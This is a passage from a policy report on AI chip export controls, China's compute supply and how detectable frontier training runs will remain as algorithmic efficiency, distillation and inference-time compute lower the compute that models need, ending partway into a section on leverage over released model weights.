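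Private companies will do much of the checking, as they do in banking. The bureau's role is to review their paperwork, investigate suspicious cases and punish companies that lie. An export agency's staff can do this for checks on identity and location, though Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether the bureau has enough capacity even for the new country rules. The bureau could also refuse a licence because a developer's model had failed a safeguard test, but someone else would have to run the test.

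## How much frontier training lies outside US-aligned chip supply

A safeguard condition on chips or cloud access binds only developers that need American-designed hardware, and most of those that might do without it are Chinese. Perhaps 6 percent of the computing used to train models at or near the frontier now runs on chips on which the United States and its partners could not impose conditions. By 2030 the share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 percent. The range is wide because Chinese developers disclose little about their hardware and get it in four ways that differ greatly in how far conditions could apply.

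### Four ways Chinese developers get computing

| Source of computing | Rough size | Could a condition reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| American-designed chips held legally in China | Probably a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | New sales yes, chips already installed barely |
| American-designed chips rented abroad | Large, but nobody has a reliable count | Yes, through the data centre |
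| Smuggled chips | Perhaps several hundred thousand H100-equivalents | No |
| Chinese chips | About 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2026 | No, except through imported parts |

The figure for legally held chips comes from subtracting other chips from Chinese companies' total. These companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over a million H100-equivalents. Much of that was Huawei hardware. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

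Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 could change this quickly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that if China imported three million H200s in 2026, its own chip industry could not supply as much computing power before 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that Chinese labs with such chips could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50 percent more. Licences for new sales could require safeguards, as they already set conditions on customers and model weights. Once chips are in a Chinese data centre, the exporting government can do little except refuse further sales.

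The chips that Chinese firms rent abroad are the easiest for US controls to reach, because they are outside China and the companies that run them need American suppliers for their next generation of hardware. On 12 November 2026, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* cited a Reuters report that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving computing capacity abroad, and that smaller laboratories were considering the same. These companies feared a crackdown, and the American rule on remote access came out four days later. It is hard to say how much computing Chinese firms rent, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how they use it without something like a know-your-customer scheme.

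Renting and smuggling can involve the same companies. Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore, rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Croucher's *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (2026) reports that investigators have examined whether Megaspeed's chips also reached China, which the company denies. According to *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List on 23 November, after reportedly stalling for months.

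The only recent figure for smuggled chips is weak. An opinion article, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), estimates that Chinese buyers hold $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips. If each cost $40,000 and performed like Nvidia's B300, that would be 250,000 chips, or about 625,000 H100-equivalents. The real number is probably lower because smugglers charge a premium and many of the chips are older. Safeguard clauses would not work on these chips, since buyers who obtained them illegally have no supplier that could enforce the terms.

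Rhodium's projections imply that shutting off remote access, smuggling and H200 sales would leave Chinese firms with about 40 percent less computing in 2027 than a policy that let them rent American chips through American hyperscalers. The American stock of computing would be about 12 times what Chinese firms could use under the tighter policy, compared with 7 times under the looser one. Under the tighter policy, Chinese firms would rely on Chinese chips and American chips already in China.

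### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and China's other chip designers compete with it for the same scarce memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The new Ascend 950 performs about half as many operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's projected output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

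IFP's estimate, which David Feith cited in testimony in June 2026, is lower still. It puts Huawei's 2026 production at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or 1 to 2 percent of American production. At 2.5 H100s to each B300, the upper figure is 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's median. Both estimates put Huawei's output far below Nvidia's.

The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce its own high-bandwidth memory. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips, only about 240,000 will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind that is better suited to reading prompts than to training. The rest use stockpiled or smuggled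 memory.

Earlier Huawei chips relied more on foreign parts than they appeared to. When engineers took apart an Ascend 910C, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Tighter control of those parts could still reduce Huawei's output, but it could not be used to set safeguards for AI developers, because TSMC has no contract with the developer that trains a model on a diverted processor.

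The other limit is manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density that Nvidia gets from TSMC. Epoch AI expects a gap of about that size to last through 2030. Huawei can compensate by using larger chips and more of them, but larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, and linking thousands of weaker chips wastes time on communication between them.

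The table shows how Epoch AI's projections depend on memory.

| Year and assumption | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese memory only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with smuggled memory at ten times the domestic supply | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

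Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 figure depends on an 18-fold increase over four years in China's capacity to produce this memory.

A small share of the total AI computing supply can still be a large amount. Huawei's output from 2026 alone could repeat Grok 4's training run, which took 40,000 H100-years, about 22 times in a year if the chips reached the same share of their peak speed and did nothing else. In practice, they will also be used for other work and will run less efficiently. But a requirement meant to keep every capable model from helping with a weapon has to account for the absolute amount of computing, and China already has enough to train such a model.

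### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one example. Cottier and Bye, of Epoch AI, estimated how much power its computers draw by using satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on its buildings, which indicate how much heat the computers give off. They then looked at when each building began operating and which Huawei chips were on sale about four months earlier.

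Cottier and Bye estimate Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's cost so far at $6.4 billion and projects a capacity of 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

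If Horinger's chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, the whole site could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about six months. At 25 percent, which may be more realistic given the state of Huawei's software, it would take over nine months. Such a run would be possible but unattractive, because the campus probably serves many customers and a frontier developer would have moved on by two model generations before it finished. The estimate assumes that the buildings contain only Huawei chips, which is reasonable for Huawei's own campus but would not be elsewhere in China.

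### Serving on Chinese chips and training on them

Chinese chips have progressed further in running models than in training them. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over a two-hour sample, the model typically began answering in 277 milliseconds and produced about 138 tokens a second for each user. Those are respectable commercial speeds, although the system had less to compute because it had stored results for most of the input.

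None of this shows that DeepSeek trained the model on Huawei chips. Training is harder than serving, where the weights stay fixed and engineers can tune the software to one model on one kind of chip. In training, a fault in a few chips can hold up all the others. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. When DeepSeek's V4 came out, the South China Morning Post wrote that cutting-edge Chinese models still relied on advanced American chips for training.

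There are exceptions, mostly in the form of developers' own claims:

- Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, from scratch on 8,192 Ascend chips. From its size and its 13.2 trillion tokens of training data, the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP. That matches the EU's systemic-risk threshold but is only a fiftieth of Grok 4's total.
- Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats it as an open question whether this is technically plausible. If the accelerators matched the Ascend 910C and ran at 30 percent of peak, two months on that cluster would give about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the Grok 4 run.
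- A team led by Huawei says it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models*. Post-training adjusts a model that already exists, so this does not show that anyone could have built the model on those chips.

Meituan's claim is the most important of these for a safeguard requirement. If it is accurate, Meituan has already trained a model not very far from the frontier on hardware that no American condition covers. In an earlier assessment, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but said they could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost when they had to.

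Moving more serving to Chinese chips could free high-end computing for training the next generation of frontier models, Zhong Xinlong of the Chinese research institute CCID told Science and Technology Daily in *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). This shift would also weaken any condition on serving, because a developer can ignore Amazon's or Microsoft's requirements for the users it serves from Huawei chips in China. Outside China, many Chinese models are served from data centres full of American chips, which Bresnick (2026) criticises in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. A condition on those data centres would still apply.

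Developers outside China have little chance of switching to Huawei chips for now. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company had put overseas chip sales on hold. TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei's cloud business was launching an Ascend 950 computing service abroad, so foreign developers may soon be able to rent a small amount of Huawei computing power.

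### Why three measures give different answers

Very little of the world's AI compute lies outside US-aligned chip supply. Huawei's output from 2025 and 2026, plus its older chips, comes to around 1.6 million H100-equivalents. World AI compute was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and will be near 50 million at the end of 2026 if it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. Huawei chips would then be about 3 percent of the total. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates of 15 percent for China and 70 percent for the United States, but the figure for China is older and covers all of China's computing, including American chips.

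The share of frontier developers that are Chinese is a poor guide to how much frontier training lies outside US-aligned chip supply, because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are outside American jurisdiction but have done much of their training on American chips. The share also depends heavily on how the frontier is defined. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. If the frontier includes every developer within nine months of the leader, it takes in the five large American developers and at least these four Chinese ones, which would make up 44 percent of the nine. With a three-month cut-off, the Chinese share falls to zero.

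The most direct measure is the share of recent near-frontier training runs that used only Chinese chips. The latest large models from each of those nine developers, plus Meituan's, make ten runs. Assuming none of the other nine was trained wholly on Chinese hardware, the share is one in ten if Meituan's claim is true and zero if it is false. With so few runs, a single announcement could double the figure, and developers with smuggled chips have good reason not to describe their clusters.

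Shares of computing power also understate how capable Chinese models are. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee found that Chinese open-weight models perform near the frontier, and that much of their apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer that trains on another model's answers can match an ability with less computing than the original required. The developer then depends less on chips and more on access to the models it copies.

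### A low, middle and high estimate

The three measures can be combined into an estimate of the share of near-frontier training compute that no US-aligned condition would reach. If American developers have *g* times as much computing as Chinese ones, and a fraction *f* of the Chinese computing used for training is beyond reach, then:

share beyond reach = f ÷ (1 + g)

Wang estimates that *g* is around 7 now, and Rhodium projects the same for 2027. At that ratio, Chinese developers have about 12.5 percent of the two countries' combined computing power. The value of *f* is a judgement.

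| Case | Assumptions for late 2026 | Result | Assumptions for 2030 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | g = 7; a quarter beyond reach, because developers keep Chinese chips mostly for serving | 3% | g = 5; Chinese chip output grows slowly and developers rent from American hyperscalers, leaving a quarter beyond reach | 4% |
| Middle | g = 7; half beyond reach | 6% | g = 10; tight controls leave Chinese developers with almost nothing but hardware beyond reach | 9% |
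| High | g = 7; all beyond reach, because conditions fail or Beijing forbids companies to accept them | 13% | g = 3; Chinese chip output grows quickly, and again no condition works | 25% |

The ratios of 5 and 3 for 2030 come from Rhodium's looser policy scenario, with weak and strong expansion of Chinese chip-making respectively. Under its tighter policy scenario the ratios would be 17 and 5, so the middle case uses a value in between. The formula assumes that both countries devote the same share of their computing to training. It also leaves out developers in other countries, nearly all of whom use American-designed chips, so the true shares are slightly lower than those calculated.

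The high estimate for today is hard to believe if it considers only hardware, because Chinese developers train on rented American chips that Washington can reach. It is more plausible if it also accounts for politics, because Beijing could tell its companies to refuse a foreign government's safeguard conditions. The companies would then have to give up the chips or hide what they were doing.

Six percent of near-frontier training is enough to produce several capable models with weak safeguards, so a requirement that reaches the other 94 percent would not necessarily be 94 percent effective. The 6 percent estimate is more useful for judging how much pressure the requirement could put on developers as a group than for predicting how much misuse it would prevent.

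### What tighter controls would do

Supporters of stricter chip controls expect them to hold Chinese developers back for years. Rhodium associates this view with Anthropic and many national-security hawks, who believe that AI may soon build its own successors and that the country ahead at that point could gain a decisive lead. They also argue on safety grounds that the United States can risk slowing its own frontier development only if China slows down too.

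Recent events give them some support. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described developers in serious difficulty in November, as the Commerce Department restricted rented chips and American AI companies clamped down on copying from their models. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Conversely, the Institute for Security and Technology concluded in February that H200 sales would help Chinese firms make up for their computing shortage in the short term.

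Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and give up the chance to keep China dependent on American computing. Controls could plausibly speed up self-reliance by improving the software for Chinese chips. Nvidia's own software improved partly because the most demanding developers kept finding and reporting its faults. Epoch AI thinks export controls could start the same process at Huawei by pushing more Chinese work onto its Ascend chips, though it says this is still at an early stage.

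The weak point in Huang's argument is the assumption that selling chips to China would slow its domestic chip-making. Beijing already discourages companies from relying on American chips, and IFP expected H200 exports to do little to slow China's own efforts. If China will build its chip industry as fast as it can whether the US sells it chips or restricts them, sales add to its computing power without making it much more dependent on American suppliers. Rhodium models both a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip-making under each policy, so its scenarios cannot show whether controls cause the stronger one.

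Rhodium's figures for 2027 imply that Chinese firms would have computing equal to about 14% of the American stock under the looser policy and 8% under the tighter one. Most of that 8% is beyond the reach of US safeguard conditions under either policy. Tightening would therefore leave the amount of uncovered computing about the same and remove the other 6 percentage points, much of which conditions could have covered. This helps if the goal is less frontier training in China, but a government that cuts a developer off completely has nothing left to withhold if the developer drops its safeguards.

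A safeguard condition would reach furthest if Chinese demand went through American hyperscalers, as in Rhodium's looser policy. But this would also give Chinese developers more computing power, and its value would depend on Washington requiring safeguards, which the November rule does not do. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of its two policies is most likely, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation. Chinese developers might then get enough American chips to stay close to the frontier and enough warning of a cut-off to invest in alternatives.

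### China's own rules and the talks with Washington

A developer outside US-aligned supply may still have safeguards, because Chinese law requires some. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

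A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee is more detailed than anything in California's or the EU's law. It says developers should reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or harmful. They should also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95 percent of those used in a test. These are pass marks for two of the eight candidate safeguards, data exclusion and refusal training.

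However, the document was written to address different harms. Most of its 31 listed risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and people's personal rights. It mentions malicious software and biological and chemical weapons as dangers that deserve attention, but sets no separate test for them. A refusal rate of 95 percent would also be a low standard for help with a weapon, because one request in twenty could still succeed and a user can keep asking. The 2023 measures also do not cover models offered only to people outside mainland China, which matters because Chinese developers release many of their models as open weights.

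In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that preventing misuse was one of the proposal's aims. In early November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

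The draft controls would apply to a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and exports of open-source technology would get simpler licensing. The draft could therefore stop a Chinese company from installing a powerful model in a foreign data centre but still allow foreign users to send that model harmful requests over the internet.

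An agreement between the US and Chinese governments could cover developers that neither could reach alone. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control at all times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

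Nothing announced so far commits either country to a list of misuse safeguards, a way of testing them or a right to inspect the other's developers. The most useful practical step came two months earlier, when Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Through that channel, one government could tell the other that a model had helped someone prepare an attack. The government that received the warning would then decide what to do about the model.

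## Whether frontier training will stay large enough to detect

Conditions on training assume that anyone building a dangerous model needs so many chips that a supplier will notice. Anthropic gave a reason to doubt this on 4 December 2026, when co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. They included models that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) added that the figure includes the later stages of training, and called the news really bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

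A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP still takes 48,000 H100s for 60 days, which is hard to miss. But the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, and developers have other ways to reduce it.

### How fast the requirement falls

The usual estimate is a factor of three a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

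compute needed = compute needed today ÷ rᵗ

With *r* = 3, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1×10²⁵ in two years and 1.2×10²⁴ in four. A 60-day training run that needs 48,000 H100s today would then need about 5,300 in two years and about 600 in four. At the 2023 cloud prices that Heim and Egan used, the cost would fall from $350 million to around $4 million over those four years. Six hundred chips is below the limit in the November 2026 rule, which lets a foreign data centre rent about 760 to a Chinese developer without a licence. Even today, a customer that kept 760 H100s busy for a year could train a model with nearly 10²⁵ FLOP.

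The true rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training (later adjustments to the model), with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower figure by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

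| Basis for the rate | Fall per year | FLOP needed after two years | FLOP needed after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9-fold | 3×10²⁵ | 8×10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 1.2×10²⁵ | 1.6×10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, including post-training | 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 10²² |

Algorithmic progress may help small training runs less than the measured trend suggests, which favours detection. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. If most progress is like this,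 part of the measured trend comes from developers using more compute, and a developer who keeps runs small and waits for better algorithms will gain less than threefold a year. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

Patel and Han suspect, however, that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, because a small model has less capacity to waste on low-quality data. Those gains would go to developers whose training runs fall below a compute threshold.

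Progress may also have sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks we should start by assuming a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used the larger clusters it had acquired in the meantime. If so, part of the improvement came from bigger runs, which a provider could detect. McCandlish expects faster progress as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

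### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that this usually reduces compute by up to about tenfold. The largest reduction it cites is fiftyfold, for MiniMA, a small model distilled from one of Meta's Llama models. Neither model was anywhere near the frontier, so it is unclear whether a frontier developer could achieve as large a reduction.

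A tenfold reduction in training compute from distillation is equivalent to about two years of efficiency gains at threefold a year. But distillation can only copy abilities that another model already has, so it helps developers who are behind much more than those at the frontier. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss related techniques that can produce a student model that outperforms its teacher, though these reduce compute by less, a factor of two to five in one set of experiments.

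They also describe a developer that trains a large teacher model, never releases it, and sells only a small student model that falls below the legal threshold. A cloud provider would have a good chance of noticing the teacher's training run, while a regulator that looked only at products on the market would not.

### Training spread over several sites

A developer could avoid having one conspicuous cluster by splitting a training run among several. This can slow training, because links between sites carry much less data than the cables inside a data centre, and the chips may have to wait for one another.

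Large developers have ordinary reasons to spread training across several clusters. Epoch AI finds that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. As runs approach the longest duration that makes commercial sense, developers may use more clusters instead. This hides very little, because each site is still enormous.

Decentralised training, in which many parties contribute modest numbers of chips over the internet, would be harder to detect, but it has been far smaller than frontier training. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, which works out at about 6×10²² FLOP. Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI, used about 8,000 times as much. Efficiency gains of threefold a year would take about eight years to close a gap of that size, though the gap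 is now smaller because later decentralised runs have been larger.

A more realistic worry is that a developer will rent from several companies and keep each contract small. A 60-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 contracts of 700 H100s each, which would be very hard to arrange quietly. In two years, training a model of the same ability would take about eight such contracts, and in four years, one. These numbers would be somewhat higher if they accounted for the speed lost by splitting the run. Ansari notes that programs for recognising training also become less accurate when a developer splits a run among providers.

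### Computing at inference in place of training

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, the largest reduction they report is a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which takes 100,000 to a million times more inference compute. Ansari gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass, but perhaps 10²⁴ when it can make repeated attempts or reason at length.

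If an ordinary answer costs the developer one cent, an answer of the same quality from the smaller model would cost between $1 and $10. A chatbot with a billion users could not afford that, and the extra chips it needed would be easy to notice. Someone who wanted only a few hundred answers could easily afford it. The cost of a given level of AI performance is also falling, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that it is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

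Like repeated attempts, this is a better substitute for training in hacking than in laboratory biology, where answers are slow to check.

### Why the newest abilities may stay visible

Leading AI developers also benefit from efficiency gains, but so far they have used them to build better models rather than to cut computing costs. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, outpacing efficiency gains, which are usually estimated at threefold a year. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

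Total spending is weak evidence of the size of any single run, though. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025, when Grok 3 came out, and projected from past trends that there would be around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Anthropic's disclosure makes those projections look high. Outsiders have also had trouble estimating the training compute of individual models. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3×10²⁶ FLOP, but wrote in a reply to backslashN that he now thinks several of them took less than 10²⁶.

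Nesov still doubts that the most dangerous models are that small. McCandlish said "most" Claude models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could be larger. If training Fable 5.0 took 3×10²⁶ FLOP, and methods developed since then are three times as efficient, another developer would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it today. Nesov expects Anthropic's next, larger model to take about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. These are one person's estimates, but the reasoning is sound as long as more compute keeps making models more capable.

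The largest training run doesn't always produce the most capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A provider that looked for the largest run would have found Grok 4 and could have missed a more dangerous model.

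The size of a developer's whole computing budget may be a better sign of frontier work than the size of any single training run. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 8,000 H100s for a year, which is less than 1 percent of the computing Anthropic had in use in December 2025. A run of that size could go unnoticed among a large developer's other jobs, but the developer's total use could not. The experiments that make its final runs so efficient also need a great deal of compute. Conditions on large customers that cover every model they make would therefore stay effective longer than conditions on large runs. They would still miss a small company that copied the results.

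### Which way a threshold should move

Some people who want to keep thresholds propose raising them, while others propose lowering them. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarises, recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. This would keep the rules focused on the frontier as ordinary models use more training compute. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024.

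Anthropic, by contrast, has called for a lower threshold. It described 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic trains more efficiently. By Anthropic's figures, the change Erben and colleagues wanted would have removed most of the 2026 Claude models from the EU's automatic presumption of systemic risk.

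The two proposals serve different purposes. A threshold meant to single out the leading developers should rise with the frontier, but one meant to catch everybody with a particular dangerous ability has to fall by about a factor of three each year, and it soon covers a very large number of customers. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the provider would be examining anybody who could spend about $4 million, rather than a few dozen companies with contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One could no longer argue that the scheme is a light burden.

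Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, doubts that any compute threshold can work. In Ansari's account, she considers the relationship between training compute and risk unstable, and objects that thresholds ignore improvements made after training. Erben and colleagues limited their framework to training and left enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem. The evidence since then has mostly strengthened Hooker's objection. Pistillo and Villalobos propose changes that answer part of it. A student model, which is trained to copy a teacher model, would fall under the rules whenever its teacher was above the threshold, or the threshold for copied models would be ten times lower. Regulators would also count fine-tuning once it passed 15 percent of the original training compute, and take inference into account. These changes would work reasonably well for developers that report honestly,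 but a provider that sees only chip-hours cannot tell which model, if any, a customer copied.

### Counting across providers, and triggers other than compute

Pooling customer records, as Heim and Egan proposed, would reveal a training run split among several clouds. It is the only one of the fixes that uses information providers already have. But the pool must include more companies as training requires fewer chips. Barely ten providers could host a tenth of a frontier run in 2024, while a great many can supply 600 chips. The records also omit chips that developers own.

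In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss as a shared basis for safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would agree on common loss limits, and each would promise not to cross the next one until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects gains in efficiency. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called it much better than compute alone. Mowshowitz warns, however, that differences in data and in how models divide up text make scores hard to compare between companies.

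Loss also leaves out everything after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's view, such a limit would give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

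A trigger based on tested capability avoids most of these difficulties. It applies to any model that can give expert help with a weapon, whether the developer trained it from scratch, copied it or let it think for an hour. But testers need a finished or partly finished model, so the trigger comes too late to stop the training. They also have to know that the model exists. Compute records can lead them to large developers, and public release will reveal others, but they could miss a small developer that trains privately.

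The most workable combination would use a customer's total computing to decide whom to examine, and tests to decide which safeguards the customer's models need. Loss would be a useful extra measurement when developers are willing to share it. A provider can't calculate loss from its own records, so someone else would have to certify it to the provider, as with test results.

### How long the advantage lasts

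Detection gives a government some control over who is first to a new ability. Its duration depends on how far the first run was above the smallest run a provider would notice:

years of visibility = log(first run ÷ smallest noticeable run) ÷ log r

If the first model with a given ability takes 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year, providers that notice any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP can detect such runs for about 3.6 years. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, they can detect them for 1.7 years. For a first model that takes only 10²⁶ FLOP, those periods shrink to 2.1 years and one year. Providers that notice only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would not detect even the original training of that smaller model.

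Copying shortens the period further. If it cut the compute needed tenfold, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model within the 10²⁵ limit as soon as it obtained enough of that model's outputs. The six- to seven-month lag of open-weight models on hacking tests, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) also report in *The Epoch Brief*, suggests that followers already move faster than the formula implies. Some followers train with enough compute that a provider might still detect them, but the spread would slow only if the conditions bound them too.

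A six-month lead helps more against some dangers than others. Defenders can use that time to find software flaws and repair many of them before attackers gain the same ability. The lead is much less useful against a biological weapon, because vaccines and protective equipment usually take longer than six months to develop and distribute.

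## What leverage remains once model weights exist

A government that learns of a dangerous model after training has ended may still influence how people use it. The government's influence depends mostly on who holds the weights.

| Where the weights are | Who can still impose a safeguard | Means | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
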